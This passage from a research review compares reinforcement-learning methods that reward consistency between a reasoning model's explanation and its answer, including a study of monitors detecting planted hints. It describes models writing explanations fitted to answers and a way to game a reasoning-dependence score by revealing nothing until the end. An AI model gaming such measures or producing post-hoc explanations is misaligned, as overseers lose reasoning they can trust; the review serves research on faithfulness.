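pᵢ = average over the answer's tokens of p_ref(token | q, rᵢ, earlier answer tokens)

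The software caps pᵢ at 0.95. A response earns a bonus if its capped value is no more than 0.01 below the average for the right answers in its group. The total reward is

R = accuracy + format + 0.5 · accuracy · 1[bonus earned]

Since the bonus is multiplied by accuracy, a wrong answer gets no bonus for agreeing with its explanation. Comparing responses within a group also helps because they share a question and a right answer, so differences in pᵢ come from the explanations. But on easy questions, the reference model may give the right answer a probability near 1 regardless of the explanation. All the right answers then reach the cap and earn the bonus, so the reward no longer favors agreement.

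Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, which they think falls too heavily on explanations because explanations are longer than answers. The table shows the effect of each change separately. Its first three columns of figures give the percent accuracy on videos from the kitchens used in training, from new kitchens, and from new places with new tasks.

| Training | Same kitchens | New kitchens | New places and tasks | Agreement |
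|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0% |
| Reference model answers again | 55.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4% |

Agreement rose by 24.5 points. Removing the penalty accounts for about half of that rise, and for 4.6 of the 6.7 points of accuracy gained on the hardest videos. The bonus added about 12 points of agreement and between 1.6 and 2.6 points of accuracy.

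In the third row, the reference model wrote a new answer from each explanation, and the explanation earned a reward if that answer was right. This produced the highest agreement but lower accuracy than removing the penalty. The researchers blame the lower accuracy on the randomness of sampling a new answer.

### ACRE: the same explanation with shuffled options

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use multiple-choice questions to check the explanation. In their method, ACRE, the model writes an explanation and an answer. The software then shuffles the options, gives the model the same explanation again and asks for a second answer. The two answers determine an extra reward, on top of the usual one for the first answer:

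| Outcome | Extra reward | Total, with 1 for a right first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1 | 2 |
| Only the first right | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Only the second right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The same wrong answer twice | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Two different wrong answers | 0 | 0 |

Unlike GRPO-CARE, ACRE rewards agreement on wrong answers. When the first answer is right, a right second answer adds only 0.1 to the reward. The effect is larger when the first answer is wrong but the explanation leads to the right answer on the second try, because the model then gets 0.9 instead of nothing. A sound explanation can therefore still earn a reward despite a slip at the end.

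A test of the settings supports this reading. On MMVU, a set of questions about expert-level videos, accuracy was 60.8% with GRPO and 65.6% with ACRE. Raising 0.9 to 1, which removes the extra reward for a second right answer, gave 64.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on rewarding agreement between right answers. The 65.6% is probably slightly too high because the researchers also used MMVU to compare settings. ACRE gained an average of 2.2 points over GRPO on three video benchmarks and 1.5 on two mathematics benchmarks, but it took 24% more computing time in one comparison.

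GPT-4o mini judged whether explanations and answers agreed. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, they agreed 85.2% of the time before reinforcement learning, 81.3% after GRPO and 87.5% after ACRE. On MMVU the rates were 82.3%, 79.7% and 82.8%, so agreement after ACRE was only 0.5 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning.

On the shuffling test, by contrast, the model gave the same answer before and after the shuffle on 31.4% of MMVU questions before reinforcement learning, 49.8% after GRPO and 74.6% after ACRE. On another video benchmark, the rate before reinforcement learning was only 5.9%, far below what guessing would produce. Huang and colleagues attribute this to explanations that often ended with a letter, such as "thus the answer is (C)", which the model kept choosing after the options had moved. The model failed the test because it relied heavily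 on its explanation, whereas a model that ignored its explanation and answered from the video would pass. A higher score therefore shows less copying of letters but doesn't show greater use of the reasoning.

Their diagnosis also seems to conflict with the one from Cao and colleagues, who report that a published video model's responses on MMVU combine correct reasoning with a wrong answer in 18.4% of cases and the reverse in only 2.5%. If so, by the inequality in the first section, forcing agreement would raise the model's accuracy from 62.9% to about 79%. That is above the 75.4% that Chen and colleagues list for GPT-4o, which is hard to believe of a model with 7 billion parameters. "Correct reasoning" probably includes explanations that contain no errors but don't reach the right option.

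### CORA: a separate classifier for agreement

CORA, the remedy from Cao and colleagues, rewards agreement directly. The reward is the probability of agreement estimated by the small entailment classifier described earlier, which was trained on about 72,000 of the responses GPT-5 had labeled. On mathematics, the classifier misses about a quarter of the inconsistent responses.

Adding the classifier's score to the answer reward causes trouble late in training. If every response in a group is right, the answer rewards are all equal, so any differences in the total come from the agreement scores. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies even small differences. CORA normalizes the two rewards separately:

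Aᵢ = α · (task rewardᵢ − mean) / std + β · (agreement rewardᵢ − mean) / std

The task reward covers the answer and the format. The weight β limits how strongly the agreement reward can affect training, even when all the answers are right. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, α was 1, and β was 0.5 for mathematics and puzzles and 0.05 for spatial questions.

The paper also multiplies the agreement reward by a second weight, λ, that shrinks during some training runs. In the formula as printed, λ cancels out because it scales both the scores and the standard deviation. The schedule for λ therefore mainly determines whether the agreement reward is on or off. In this model's spatial training, agreement counted for only about 100 steps, from when the reward started until λ fell below the cutoff.

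The results vary a lot. Each cell below gives the figure after ordinary GRPO, then after CORA.

| Model | Benchmark | Inconsistent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PuzzleVQA | 16.3% → 3.4% | 76.1% → 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVision | 15.8% → 8.3% | 13.0% → 17.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | PuzzleVQA | 30.2% → 5.0% | 77.0% → 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MathVista | 10.1% → 15.1% | 59.4% → 61.3% |
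| Qwen2-VL-2B | PuzzleVQA | 100% → 99.9% | 51.1% → 63.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | MathVision | 47.0% → 54.8% | 15.4% → 11.7% |

Inconsistency fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy rose in 15. Inconsistency fell on every benchmark for both 7-billion-parameter models, and all three increases were in the smaller models. The researchers suggest that an agreement reward works only when the explanation is meaningful, and that small models may not write meaningful explanations.

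Some of the accuracy gains probably have little to do with agreement. The smallest model gained 12 points on PuzzleVQA while remaining almost completely inconsistent. The larger model's 4-point gain on MathVision starts from 13.0%, well below the 19.0% that the 3-billion-parameter model reached with the same method. The larger model's GRPO run may therefore have gone badly. The paper appears to report one run per setting, so chance is hard to rule out. It also gives conflicting figures for this case, as a breakdown of the larger model's MathVision responses implies inconsistency of about 61% before and 31% after.

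Stronger pressure toward agreement lowered accuracy. When the researchers added the two rewards together instead of normalizing them separately, inconsistency on PuzzleVQA fell to 0.6%, but accuracy was 75.3%, slightly lower than with no agreement reward. When they replaced the classifier with GPT-4o mini in the spatial training, inconsistency was 6.0%, compared with 7.4% for CORA, but accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 78.2%. More responses were consistent but wrong (22.1%, compared with 19.0%).

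### Rita: support for the right answer

Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, study a task where the model must find an object that fits a request, such as something to hold soapy water while rinsing dishes. The model answers by drawing a labelled box around the object. The usual reward is the area where the model's box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Because this reward depends only on the boxes, a model can earn full reward for a box around scissors while describing a knife.

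The researchers tested a model before and after training with this reward. The share of 10,000 test cases in which the model gave a right box with a wrong label rose from 4.0% to 5.0%, a statistically significant increase. Among the boxes that became right after training, 15.8% had a wrong label, compared with 6.5% of the right boxes before training. This comparison exaggerates the effect, since the newly corrected cases are presumably harder. The labels are part of the answer, and the researchers did not judge the thinking text itself.

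Their method, Rita, scores an explanation by how likely it makes the reference answer, which is the correct one from the training data. With a* as that answer, L as its length in tokens and overlap as defined above, the two new rewards are

R_think = (1/L) · Σₜ p(a*ₜ | q, r, earlier tokens of a*)

R_cons = (overlap − 0.1) · R_think

To compute the first reward, the software replaces the model's answer with a* and reads off the probabilities, so the model never has to produce a* itself. The second reward, R_cons, is meant to tie the explanation to the box the model actually drew. When the box misses, R_cons is negative, and more negative if the explanation supported the right answer.

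On requests for typical uses of objects, the share of correct labels was 83.7% with the overlap reward, 85.1% with R_think added and 86.6% with both. Adding only R_cons lowered it to 83.1%. The algebra suggests why. All the weights are 1, so the two new rewards add up to

R_think + R_cons = (0.9 + overlap) · R_think

A better explanation always increases this sum, even when the box misses. With R_cons alone, a better explanation lowers the reward whenever the box misses, so the model learns to avoid good explanations in those cases.

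Sun and colleagues also tried scoring the model's own answer instead of the reference answer, which turns R_think into a reward for agreement. The share of correct labels was then 0.6 points lower than with no thinking reward, likely because the probability of the model's own answer mostly reflects how well that answer matches the explanation, so confident mistakes also get a high reward. Rita's gains therefore come from rewarding support for the right answer. That reward requires an answer key, which the training data already has, and an extra pass through the model for each response.

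### Improvement without an agreement reward

Answer-only training doesn't always make explanations less informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two text-only reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, using GRPO and rewards for correctness and format. They then planted misleading hints in test questions and had another model, the monitor, read the responses and judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the monitor catches the hints that influenced answers and raises few false alarms.

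The score improved even though training did not reward it, and most of the gain came in the first 300 of 800 steps. Averaged over the two models, the early gain ranged from 0.06 with science questions to 0.17 with exercises in following precise instructions. Later changes ranged from −0.04 to +0.09. The early figures use the best version from the first 300 steps, so chance inflates them somewhat. Training on hard problems gave a score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones, perhaps because the model rarely received a reward on the hard problems. The score did not reliably rise when accuracy did.

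This result and the one from Cao and colleagues can both be right, because they measure different things. A model's reasoning can mention the hint it followed and still contradict its answer, or leave out the hint and fully agree with the answer. The starting points also differ, since Xiong and colleagues began with models that had already learned to write long reasoning.

The improvement also doesn't seem to come from answers relying more on the thinking text. Higher scores went with less random output and more attention to the prompt, while attention from the answer to the thinking text tended to fall. The researchers acknowledge that a model may score well simply because it attends closely to the prompt, which contains the hints. They therefore repeated the edited-conclusion test described earlier. For the larger model, versions that did well on hints also tended to follow their thinking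 text on most tasks. For the smaller one, the link was clear in mathematics but unreliable elsewhere. In the earlier comparison of two 32-billion-parameter models, reinforcement learning had apparently made answers follow the thinking text less, so it isn't settled, even for text, whether such training strengthens or weakens this tendency.

### Text-only and larger models

The experiments on all four agreement methods used Qwen2-VL or Qwen2.5-VL models with at most 7 billion parameters. Explanations and answers may be unusually likely to disagree on image and video questions, because a model can often answer these without using its explanation. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thinking text with a sentence that contained no reasoning, accuracy changed by less than 2.3 points in 23 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other two, it rose by more than 5 points.

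Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence on text. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with an answer-only reward on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much its answers depended on its explanations. They cut each explanation after every token k and recorded the probability pₖ of the model's final answer at that point. With p_T as the probability after the whole explanation, the measure is

CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

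where JS is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. It is near zero if the model was as sure of its answer at the start as at the end.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the sufficiency score described earlier fell on 17. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. In geometry, the model learned to write out slopes and line equations and then use them. In matrix problems, it became more accurate while its explanations shrank to vague plans. On tasks that ended with low scores on both measures, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better.

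Drift therefore also occurs outside image tasks, and it seems to depend on whether the model needs the explanation. The explanation wasn't essential on many of these puzzles, although *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) describes this line of research as covering tasks where it is. On hard mathematics, where the model can't reach the answer without written steps, an answer-only reward should have more influence on the explanation.

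The evidence on frontier models is weaker. Zhao and colleagues found that closed models shared the failures of open ones but were generally more consistent and often pointed out misleading text. They attribute the difference to current open-source training. Size or training data could also explain it, and outsiders can't check which rewards the companies used. Larger models benefited more from CORA, but the models tested had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show whether the trend continues in models that may be a hundred times bigger.

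### Dependence or matching text

If a reward for agreement is based only on comparing the text of the explanation with the text of the answer, the model gets the same reward whether the explanation determined the answer or the model wrote it to fit an answer it would have given anyway.

In CORA's results on PuzzleVQA, the explanations look more like they were written to fit the answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of responses that were right and consistent rose by 11 points, while the share that were right but inconsistent fell by 10. Total accuracy hardly changed, so the model mostly kept its answers and changed its explanations. In the traffic cone example, the explanation's conclusion came to match the answer, but its argument did not improve. After CORA, the model still noted that the cone looked smaller than the trailer, which normally suggests that it is farther away, but now concluded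 that the cone's "size and position" meant it was closer.

GRPO-CARE and Rita come closer to rewarding answers that depend on the explanation, because an explanation gets a higher reward only if it changes the probability of the right answer. But none of the four papers reports editing explanations after training to see whether the answers change. Zhao and colleagues' agreement reward made answers match the reasoning again, but when they combined it with misleading training examples meant to make the model more robust, training was unstable and the model could end up relying on shortcuts.

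Instead of rewarding agreement, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, penalize individual steps that lack support and keep credit for valid partial work. They report fewer made-up claims, with accuracy at least as high in most cases.

Yu and colleagues rewarded dependence directly by adding CIR and the sufficiency score to the answer reward. Both measures rose, and accuracy matched that of answer-only training. A short period of supervised training on good explanations before reinforcement learning also raised both measures. However, a model could score well on CIR by writing text that reveals nothing until it states its answer at the very end, then copying that answer. The sufficiency score partly guards against this because it ignores exact copies of the answer.
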